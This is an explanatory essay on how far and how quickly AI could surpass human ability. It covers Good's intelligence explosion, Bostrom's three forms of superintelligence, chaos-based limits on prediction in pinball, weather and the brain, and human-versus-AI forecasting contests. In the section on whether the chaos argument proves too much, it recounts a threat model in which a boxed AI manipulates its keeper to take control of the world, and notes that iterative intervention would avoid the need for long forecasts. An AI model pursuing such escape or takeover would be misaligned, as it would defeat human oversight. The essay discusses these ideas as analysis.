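# How far AI could surpass human ability, and how quickly

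## What it would mean for AI to exceed humans

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already outperform the best people at some tasks, such as chess, and some companies hope to build systems that do so at almost everything a mind can do. Debate about that prospect concerns how far an AI system could surpass people before physical law, missing information or the task itself stopped it, and how long a system at roughly human level would take to reach that limit. The answer to one question doesn't settle the other. For example, a person might believe that AI systems could far surpass humans but will need a century to do so.

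The question of how far an intelligence could surpass ours goes back at least to 1814, when the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined one that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it, and could analyse all of this data. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) treats this picture as one of the supports for a common assumption about advanced AI, that if the world is as predictable as Laplace thought, a sufficiently intelligent agent could exploit the regularity and excel in any domain. Heninger and Johnson reject the assumption because in many systems small measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless.

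The usual way of framing the question of speed comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because his premises give a reason to think that the first such machine could build a better successor but leave open how much better, and how soon. If each generation gained half as much as the one before it, the total gain would never exceed twice the first. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, makes a similar point in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017),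 an essay on his blog The Technium. His list of imaginable minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which creates a greater one in turn, and another that can make only one such improvement.

Most writers now say "superintelligence" where Good said "ultraintelligent machine". The word means an AI system that far outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in the notes of the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*. Heninger and Johnson use the word for a more extreme case, a mind with as much computing power and memory as one likes but still bound by the laws of physics. This case is useful for studying limits because no weaker system can do anything that such a mind cannot.

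Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and a rapid takeoff takes months or less. Bostrom reserves "fast" for minutes to days and calls months or years "moderate", so two people who disagree about a "fast takeoff" may only be defining the term differently. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* takes an intermediate position on how far AI could surpass humans and how quickly. It concludes that the limits to prediction are real, but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, and that nobody can rule out AI gaining significant real-world capabilities in a fairly short time.

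### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could outperform people, which he calls speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject, summarises the differences.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom gives the example of an emulation (a computer simulation of a brain) that runs ten thousand times faster than the biological original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A thesis that takes a human four years, or about 35,000 hours, would take the emulation about three and a half hours if the work required only thought. Chemical reactions and clinical trials would take as long as they do now, and the outside world would seem very slow to a mind at that speed.

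A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, like the members of a company or academic field. It does best at work that can be divided into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. But dividing work loses some efficiency. According to the guide to Bostrom's chapter, one person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people at normal speed would find it only a bit sooner than one.

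A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals. Chimpanzees could not draft a contract even if there were more of them or they thought faster, and some intellectual work may be similarly beyond humans.

Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so all of them would become able to do the same tasks, though some sooner than others. He also expects that digital minds could have components about ten million times faster than neurons, could have more components than fit in a skull, and could be copied as often as their owners liked. Speed and number can be measured, but it is much less clear what it would mean to multiply the quality of a mind by ten. Most of the disagreement over whether "more intelligent than humans" is meaningful is about quality.

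### Headroom and ceilings

The ceiling on a task is the best performance any intelligence could reach, given physical law and the information available. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling. Heninger and Johnson point out that headroom can be small either because people already do the task almost perfectly or because the task is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly.

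*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from AI Impacts, which also published Heninger and Johnson's essay, illustrates the possibilities with three games. In tic-tac-toe, almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw, so there is nothing left to gain. In chess, the best move is hard but possible to find, and people fall short of it, since machines have played better than the best human since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times on the way back to the flippers, because its motion is chaotic, meaning that small differences at the start grow exponentially with time.

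A low ceiling on predicting the ball in pinball does not by itself put a low ceiling on playing the game. A machine that cannot predict the ball may still outscore a person by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the table. Whether AI can beat people at a task depends on exactly what the task is, and on whether there is a way to win that avoids the unpredictable part.

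Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* defines a superintelligence as a system that, in every cognitive domain, is either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal. The second option covers tasks such as tic-tac-toe, which people can already play perfectly. A superintelligence could only draw against a person who did so.

The headroom above human ability affects how quickly AI could pull ahead of people, as well as how far. AI Impacts suggests thinking in terms of a slope, which is how much additional skill a given amount of additional intelligence produces. If the slope is steep, a system slightly more intelligent than people would already be much more skilled. If it is shallow, the same system would be hard to tell from a good human professional, even if the ceiling on skill were very high.

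Kelly sees no evidence that the limit of intelligence lies far above us, and asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are relatively few real-world cognitive tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess. They think people are already close to the irreducible error in many other tasks, including forecasting and persuasion. Irreducible error is the error that no better method can remove with the information available.

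The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, whose members expect AI to advance very fast. They agree that some error is irreducible but see no reason to place that limit at the human level. Human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where there was no selection for the most accurate possible forecasts. Talent also has a long tail, so the most skilled person in a village of 100 loses to the most skilled in a city of a million, who loses to the best in the world. They compare treating the current champion as the limit to seeing that the fastest human runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

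The savanna argument gives a strong reason to doubt that evolution happened to stop just below the limit of performance on a task, if that limit could lie anywhere. But some tasks have limits low enough for people to reach easily. Competent tic-tac-toe players, for example, all play about equally well because perfect play is easy, not because of where evolution stopped. The argument therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that people are near the limit, but they can meet it one task at a time.

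### Which humans?

Narayanan and Kapoor responded that the savanna argument compares AI with the wrong humans. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they reject the biological notion of human ability. They argue that people are capable because of their tools, including AI, so progress in AI can make people more capable too. They also don't think irreducible error stays fixed over time, since better polling, for instance, makes elections easier to forecast.

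Whether an AI system exceeds humans depends on the comparison. The same system may outperform a single person but not a team with ordinary tools, people who have AI to help them, or humanity as a whole. Large organisations already do many things that no single person can. Bostrom's test for a collective superintelligence accounts for this by requiring the system to vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many very general domains, as Leo and Pablo summarise it in *Collective superintelligence*. The standard also changes over time. Bostrom remarks that present-day humanity might come close to counting as superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene, and Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same of modern humans compared with pre-technological ones.

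Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who have AI help, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. They are partly right, because if a forecaster with a good program does as well as the best program alone, people have kept pace in a way that matters to employers and governments. But this comparison nearly guarantees that AI won't come out ahead, since a team that includes the AI can always do whatever the AI recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess the human member of such a team can hardly do better than defer, in which case the person adds nothing. It would be better to measure how much people still contribute, which could even be negative when speed matters. They reply that few real tasks require superhuman speed, and that in those few, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts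 and stay in charge of the whole.

The right human baseline depends on the question. To judge whether an AI system could take over a given job, it is natural to compare it with the person or team who does the job now, with the tools they have. AI Impacts is concerned with whether people could stop an AI system that tried to take control of the future from them, so it considers humans with the help of narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks). That is sensible because people in such a contest would use everything they had, but it assumes that their AI helpers would be good enough and would stay on their side.

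### Whether intelligence has a scale

Kelly rejects the assumption behind all of this, that "more intelligent than humans" means something. He thinks intelligence is a complex of many kinds of thinking that can't be ranked along a single dimension. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, for example. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly expects AI systems to exceed people in many such respects, but he doesn't expect any one system to do everything better, because engineers always face trade-offs and a machine that does everything will perform worse than specialised ones.

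Narayanan and Kapoor agree that intelligence has no one-dimensional scale, and they propose to talk instead about power, the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that power is what matters for the effects of AI, and that humanity's power has grown through knowledge and technology while human biology has hardly changed. Bostrom (2009), in the short essay *Superintelligence* (not his later book of the same title), drew a different lesson from the same history. He wrote that a human mind had to come up with every one of those technologies, so brain power is arguably the main limit on the pace of civilisation. Both readings fit the history, but they diverge on what happens when something other than a human brain supplies the ideas.

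The AI Futures Project's favourite response to the objection is a parody paper dated 1 April, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017). It offers seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it could refer to height, volume, weight, or even the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, and any machine will be larger on some measures and smaller on others. Another is that a machine together with a human is always larger than the machine alone, which is the same reasoning as measuring AI against people who have AI help. The parody appeared some weeks before Kelly's essay, so it was aimed at arguments already in circulation.

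The AI Futures Project concludes that some comparisons are clear even though borderline ones are not. There may be no answer to whether a very long, very thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Likewise, nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

The parody's reasoning is sound. If one thing exceeds another on every measure that anyone cares about, it comes out ahead however one weights the measures, so the lack of an agreed scale does not matter. Kelly is right that no such ranking exists between a squirrel and a calculator. But his claim that no single AI system will ever be ahead of people on every measure is a prediction about engineering, and it could turn out false. A designer with a fixed budget faces trade-offs, but a system with a far larger budget could still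 beat a smaller one at everything, and a system that can call on specialised programs need not do everything with the same part. The parody cannot establish that such a system is possible, but it does rebut the claim that the idea is nonsense.

Muehlhauser (2012) reports a finding by Legg and Hutter (2007) that definitions of intelligence across the cognitive sciences tend towards one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor call power, and it has the same weakness, since somebody must still decide how much each goal and environment counts. Talking about power instead of intelligence is therefore a weaker answer to the objection about scales than it first appears. The change is more useful for their argument about safety, because they accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely and want to keep capable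 systems from acquiring power. Headroom needs no general scale, because it applies to one task at a time.

As of October 2026, no AI system far outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Machines have played chess better than the best humans for almost thirty years, but a chess program can only play chess. Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, are much more general. In 2025, the AI Futures Project described doctors, lawyers and programmers who already relied on them, and its members judged that the models were close to replacing a paralegal or a politician's staffer. The models have improved considerably since then.

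## How chaos limits prediction

Heninger and Johnson base their answer to Laplace on chaos, the exponential growth of small differences. A chaotic system can obey simple, exact laws, so an intelligence that knew the system's starting state perfectly could in principle calculate its whole future. But nobody knows a starting state perfectly. Instruments have finite precision, computers round off numbers, outside forces disturb the system, and heat and quantum effects add noise at the smallest scales.

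A short calculation gives the distance that a forecast can reach. If it starts with a small error δ₀, then after a time t the error is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby paths separate. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, such as the typical difference between the weather on two unrelated days in the same season. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the prediction horizon, the time after which the forecast is no better than long-run averages:

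T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The initial error appears only inside the logarithm, so better measurement extends a forecast only slightly. If errors double every day, halving the initial error extends the forecast by one day, and reducing it a thousandfold extends it by about ten. Extending it by another ten days requires another thousandfold reduction. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. Extra intelligence faces the same limit, because it can help only by reducing the initial error or correcting mistakes in the model. A forecaster who only observes the system cannot change λ, the rate at which errors grow.

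The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, varies enormously from one system to another. AI Impacts suggests that the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but is unlikely to have a Lyapunov time of less than 100,000 years. Chaos in the mantle therefore puts no practical limit on forecasting earthquakes, which are hard to predict for other reasons, such as the difficulty of measuring what happens inside a fault. To show that chaos makes a forecast impossible, one needs to know how fast errors grow as well as that the system is chaotic.

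### Pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, AI Impacts calculates the limit for a simplified version of the game. Three discs of radius R stand in a triangle, with a gap of at least L between any two. The board is flat and frictionless, the ball loses no energy when it bounces, and the player tries to keep it bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

Suppose two balls head for a disc of radius R on parallel paths a tiny distance db apart. A ball whose path runs a distance b to one side of the disc's centre hits the surface at an angle θ from the perpendicular, where b = R sin θ, so the two balls' angles differ by dθ = db/(R cos θ). Each ball rebounds at the angle at which it arrived, so their directions then differ by 2dθ. By the time they have crossed the gap L to the next disc, they are at least 2L dθ = 2L db/(R cos θ) apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, every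 bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R.

With discs of radius 2 cm set 5 cm apart, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows by a factor of at least 5^N after N bounces. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disc. At that point the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the middle of the next disc or miss it. A player who starts with an error of 1 mm reaches that point after two bounces. Improving the aim ten-million-fold, from a millimetre to the size of an atom, therefore extends the prediction by only about ten bounces. The calculation ignores any error in the ball's initial velocity, which would make prediction harder.

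AI Impacts sets too strict a limit in principle on predicting a pinball's path. It uses the size of an atom, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which nobody can know both an object's position and its velocity exactly. But for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle allows an initial error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ m, ten million times smaller than an atom. Vibrating atoms in the ball and the discs would probably spoil the forecast long before this limit mattered. Even if they didn't, the extra precision would extend the forecast by only another ten bounces.

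These numbers set a low limit on prediction, but people are not close to it. Someone who can aim to within a millimetre can plan two bounces ahead, while a machine with atomic precision could plan about 12. AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligence might predict the eighth bounce better than people can by designing sharper cameras or machining a more precise ball and board, but more thought with the same equipment would not help.

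Some people are much better at pinball than others, although no one can predict the ball's path for long. According to AI Impacts, professionals earn most of their points in parts of the board where the ball's motion isn't chaotic. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a high-scoring ramp that returns it to the flippers.

### Weather

The traditional limit for forecasting the weather is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In 1969 Edward Lorenz argued from theory that a limit exists because errors in the smallest motions of the air spread to larger and larger ones until they reach whole weather systems.

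Lorenz's limit is stricter than the horizon formula, which allows a good enough measurement to extend the forecast indefinitely. In the atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster than larger ones. Suppose that halving the initial error adds a day to the forecast, and each further halving adds two thirds as much time as the one before. The total gain then never exceeds three days, however good the measurements become. Many meteorologists reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this kind of limit.

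*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how tiny errors in a forecast spread. They grow fastest in storms and heavy rain, where they scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. Waves in the air and outflow from the cloud tops then carry them to larger scales, and after about two weeks even planet-wide patterns are unpredictable. Selz and Craig ran ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of physics, with initial errors ranging from today's size down to a thousandth of it. The forecast horizon lengthened steadily until the errors fell to about a tenth of today's, as the simple formula predicts. Reducing them further helped less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much error one tolerates. Vonich and Hakim cite other simulations in which the limit is about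 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

Forecasters already use much of this range. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine-learning models, which learn from about 40 years of past weather, now beat the best conventional models on many common measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. In the paper's tests, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for about nine days, meaning that the correlation between forecast and actual departures from normal was at least 0.6. The models are weaker on unprecedented extremes. Still, their success is a reason to be cautious about claims of impossibility. An earlier estimate held that forecasting from past data alone would take 10³⁰ years of records, but it assumed that a forecaster would search the past for a nearly identical day,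 which modern models don't do.

Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit. They started GraphCast, Google DeepMind's machine-learning weather model, from the recorded state of the atmosphere at 732 moments in 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes, and repeated the process many times. The changes were about as large as the ordinary uncertainty in the records. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average than the originals, and the smallest reduction was 77%. In 61 of the forecasts, which they tuned over 32 days, useful skill lasted for 27.5 days.

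This shows that some starting state makes GraphCast follow the real weather for most of a month. The method can't be used to forecast a month ahead, because finding such a state requires knowing the weather in advance. The adjusted states may also be no closer to the real atmosphere, since a change at the start can compensate for a mistake that GraphCast would have made later. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, another machine-learning model, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of that difference has other causes, such as Pangu-Weather accepting only one of the two snapshots that GraphCast starts from, but some of the improvement was probably specific to GraphCast.

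Models of this type may also be unable to reveal the limit. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, gave Pangu-Weather initial errors a thousand times smaller than today's. In ICON, such errors grew rapidly within hours. In Pangu-Weather, they grew about as slowly as large ones, and after three days the model underestimated the energy in the differences between forecasts by five orders of magnitude. If Pangu-Weather were right, better measurement could extend forecasts indefinitely. However, its behaviour was mostly realistic at today's error sizes, so it can forecast well without reproducing the butterfly effect.

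Newer models have not solved the problem. Selz and Craig (2026) tested six, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some, including GraphCast, appeared to have a prediction limit, but it came from numerical noise, which disappeared in two models when they ran on a different type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent models correctly spread errors to larger scales but still poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors.

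Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the gap to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. A model can learn the average effect of these motions on large-scale weather without picking up the errors they cause. In a toy model of the atmosphere, the researchers could supply the missing motions. AI models trained on the complete data showed the rapid growth of tiny errors, but their forecasts became about seven times worse. The researchers saw the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather. Tiny errors grew much faster in the version that steps forward one hour at a time than in the 24-hour version, and its forecasts stayed useful for 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

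Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, not just another run of the same model. If small errors ruined every forecast after two weeks, they argue, no starting state should have worked. They suspect that small-scale errors affect large-scale weather only weakly. Their case is stronger because a starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the month of weather it had to reproduce, so the method could not have fitted just any weather. But they chose each state knowing the outcome. Finding a state whose forecast stays close to the real weather doesn't show that measuring the true state very precisely would produce a similar forecast. Running the adjusted states in a conventional model, which they suggest as future work, would be a better test. The two-week limit still seems more likely than not to be roughly right. If it is, even an unlimited intelligence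 could extend today's useful forecasts by only several days, compared with more than two weeks if Vonich and Hakim are right.

Past the prediction horizon, a forecaster can still predict averages. Nobody can tell whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but weather records give a good estimate of the chance. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in them that people have missed. But they point out that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably with time, and that others can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start. Even the probabilities may then be impossible to estimate.

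### Chaos in the brain

Many plans depend on what particular people will do, so chaos in the brain could limit AI more than chaos in the weather. AI Impacts reports that single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in sense organs can all behave chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others. It says the Lyapunov time of chaotic neurons is typically less than a second.

The evidence is much weaker for the brain as a whole. Electrical recordings of brain activity are unpredictable, but it is hard to tell whether this is due to chaos or noise, except in unusual cases such as epileptic seizures. *Chaos in Humans*, a survey of the evidence by AI Impacts, concludes that chaos is at least possible on almost every scale relevant to human behaviour, but calls the answer "less clear than we had hoped". *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos*, a 2014 article in Nautilus magazine, describes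 the evidence for chaos in the nervous system as growing, but also notes that the 40,000 neurons that control a heart keep such regular time that a transplanted heart can work for a decade or more without outside control.

AI Impacts argues that chaos is probably useful to the brain, since evolution would otherwise have removed more of it. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) reports a computational analysis by two neuroscientists at the Japanese institute, which suggests that chaos could help brains calculate probabilities. The analysis is evidence that a brain could use chaos, but the neuroscientists did not measure a brain doing so. Heninger and Johnson leave open whether chaos amplifies atomic-scale noise enough to affect what a person says or does.

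If it does, nobody could predict a particular person's behavior for long by simulating their brain. AI Impacts claims that even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original within about a second. The horizon formula gives a limit of 0.5 × ln(1,000,000), or about seven seconds, for a Lyapunov time of half a second and an initial error of one part in a million. That is still too short to help predict how someone will vote.

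Chaos would also make the simulation harder to build. If neurons amplify noise from their proteins, the simulation has to include the proteins, and perhaps the atoms inside them, instead of treating each neuron as a simple unit. In the estimates that AI Impacts collects, a model at the level of neurons needs between 10¹² and 10¹⁷ calculations per second, while one that follows the random motion of molecules needs 10⁴³.

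But copying a particular person is a different problem from building an equally capable mind. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay points out that human brains do reliable and improbable things, such as getting people to the Moon. The commenter argues that whatever makes this possible can't depend on the details of the chaos, because chaos has no predictable benefits beyond those of random numbers, which a computer can also use. This seems right. AI Impacts raises the possibility that some human abilities need chaos to amplify quantum effects, which an ordinary computer might be unable to replicate, but it doesn't identify any such ability. A simulated brain that diverged from the original after seven seconds might still think as well as the original, just as a person who had eaten a different breakfast would have different thoughts but no less ability.

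Most predictions about people don't need a simulation either. Anyone can predict that a reliable colleague will come to work on Monday. AI Impacts accepts this and offers several explanations, including that the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic, and that people can use their own similar brains to model someone else's. It suspects that beyond the first second or so, rules of thumb might predict a person better than any detailed simulation, just as historical averages are more accurate than detailed weather models at long range. An AI system could still learn better rules of thumb than people have, because it could draw on records of far more people than anyone meets. We would need experiments on forecasting human affairs, rather than chaos theory, to find out how much better.

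### Steering instead of predicting

People can sometimes control a chaotic system that they can't predict. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for doing this with very small adjustments. A chaotic system typically passes close to many repeating cycles, but all of them are unstable, so it soon drifts away. Their method is to choose a useful cycle, wait until the system comes near it, and then slightly change one of the system's settings whenever it begins to drift. Small adjustments can have a large effect because the system is so sensitive, which is also why long forecasts of it fail.

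Steering works because each correction stops the error from compounding. Suppose a pinball player could nudge the ball after every bounce and put it back on course to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error would grow to perhaps half a millimetre by the next bounce, and then the player would correct it again. The player could keep the ball between the discs indefinitely by looking only one bounce ahead, even though nobody could predict the ball's 13th bounce if it were left alone.

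However, the corrections can never stop. In the comments on Heninger and Johnson's essay, one reader claims that even a very weak influence can control a chaotic system far into the future if measurements are precise enough. Another replies that control ends as soon as the controller loses contact with the system, and that other agents can undo the controller's work or make themselves unpredictable by basing their decisions on random numbers. Both points seem correct. AI Impacts notes that people can already influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, but that controlling it would mean adjusting the inputs every day. Controlling the whole atmosphere would take far more instruments and ways of influencing the air than anyone has.

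It is often easier to remove the chaos. Engineers can run a solid object along a track to keep it from moving chaotically, and city planners try to keep traffic flowing smoothly. AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent designer would be biased towards reducing chaos, because planning is easier in a predictable world.

### Whether the argument proves too much

People have built cities and landed on the Moon despite chaotic systems, by relying on the regular parts of the world and correcting their course as they go. An argument that AI can't carry out ambitious plans because chaos prevents the necessary predictions would rule out these human achievements too. To show that chaos restricts AI more than it restricts people, the argument must also assume that people have already found nearly all the regularity there is to find. That assumption is hard to defend, because it would also mean that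 human science is almost finished.

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue against the belief that a superintelligence could do practically anything, and their argument succeeds. They also write that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room to outperform humans. AI Impacts doubts Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's claim that people with narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence at long-term strategy.

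AI Impacts gives an example of a plan that chaos does rule out. An AI system in a sealed box says something to its keeper, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a long chain of events that ends with the AI in control of the world. Small errors would multiply at many links in this chain, so no intelligence could work out in advance which words to use. But an AI system that could watch events and intervene again would not need to, because it could take a step, see what happened and adjust, as people do. Anyone who argues from chaos that people are near the ceiling on some task therefore has to show that success depends on a forecast beyond the horizon, and that the chaos can't be avoided or corrected for along the way.

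## Forecasting human affairs

Nobody has equations for elections, wars or careers, so nobody can calculate a prediction horizon for them. Most of the evidence about the limits comes from contests in which people and computer programs predict the same kinds of events. The best people still clearly beat AI systems in mid-2025, but the two were about level by late 2026. Whether AI will improve much further depends on how much of the remaining error anyone could remove.

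### Irreducible error and learning error

Suppose that forecasters know certain facts about an event, and that a share q of all events with those facts turn out to happen. A forecaster who gives the event a probability p will have an average squared error of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is the irreducible error. It doesn't contain p, so it is the same for everyone who has the same facts, however intelligent they are. The term (p − q)² is the learning error, which comes from misjudging q. A forecaster can reduce it by studying more past cases or using a better method.

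More data can reduce either part, depending on what the data are about. Records of past elections help a forecaster estimate q, which reduces learning error. A new poll for the coming election adds to the facts the forecaster has about that election, which reduces irreducible error. Suppose events of some type happen 70% of the time, so the irreducible error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Polls then show which half of these events have a 90% chance and which half have a 50% chance. The irreducible error falls to the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is 0.17, although nobody has become better at reasoning. Anyone who claims that people are close to the irreducible error therefore has to specify what information those people have.

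Forecasting contests usually use the Brier score, which is this same squared error averaged over many questions, so lower is better. If an event has a true chance of 70%, someone who knows that chance exactly scores 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, or 0.21 on average. Someone who says 60% scores 0.22 on average, and someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25. Being wrong by ten percentage points raises the average score by only 0.01, so a small difference in scores can reflect a real difference in skill.

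Luck makes such gaps hard to detect. Over 100 independent events of this type, the forecaster who says 60% would still beat the one who says 70% about 12% of the time. The expected gap would need more than 300 events to pass the usual test for telling skill from luck. Most contests between people and AI have used fewer questions than that.

### Predicting the course of a life

*Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how far modern methods could reduce error when everyone had the same information. The data came from a study that had followed American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The organisers gave entrants almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. For half the families, they also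 supplied six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and how much material hardship it faced. Entrants had to predict the same outcomes for families whose results the organisers had withheld.

The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. They scored the entries by R², the share of squared error that a prediction removes compared with guessing the average for every family. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression model with four variables did almost as well. The size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the method, so the teams tended to go wrong on the same families.

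This suggests that better algorithms would not have helped much, but it leaves open whether the teams lacked facts about each family or enough families to learn from. To find out, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families at length for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024). They attribute irreducible error to events that happened after age nine, facts the survey never asked about, and facts it recorded only crudely. They also think learning error matters, since a few thousand families are too few to reveal a complicated pattern even if the data contain one.

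The challenge is good evidence that powerful methods add little when the information is fixed and limited. It did not compare the programs with people who tried to predict the same lives, so it is weak evidence that human forecasters are near the limit of what is possible. An intelligent forecaster could also gather more information, as the interviewers did.

### A prediction that people will keep up

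Narayanan and Kapoor think people already forecast with close to the irreducible error. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Forecasting contests can test this prediction. They were most confident that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools.

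A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Many people are not well calibrated. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a minor human limitation and say it isn't clear how much their prediction should allow for it. An AI system that beat people only because it was better calibrated might therefore not count against the prediction.

In a rival forecast, *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. But it compared AI with people who had no AI assistance, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident about teams with tools, so both forecasts could be right.

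### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is an ongoing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute. All its questions are about the future, so, as Epoch AI notes, a model can't have seen the answers in training. About half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. The contest compares models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments.

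In October 2025 the superforecasters were still well ahead of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for them and 0.101 for the best model in its sample, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been exactly right, that gap would mean GPT-4.5's were typically off by about 14 percentage points. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

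The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and that a system from the company Cassi AI has since become the first to rank above them on market questions. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models. Its overall score was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), as were the scores of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

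The human evidence in this comparison is weak. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have been resolved. The AI systems answered different questions, up to 3,076 of them, so the comparison depends on adjusting for difficulty. For market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due from each forecast's score.

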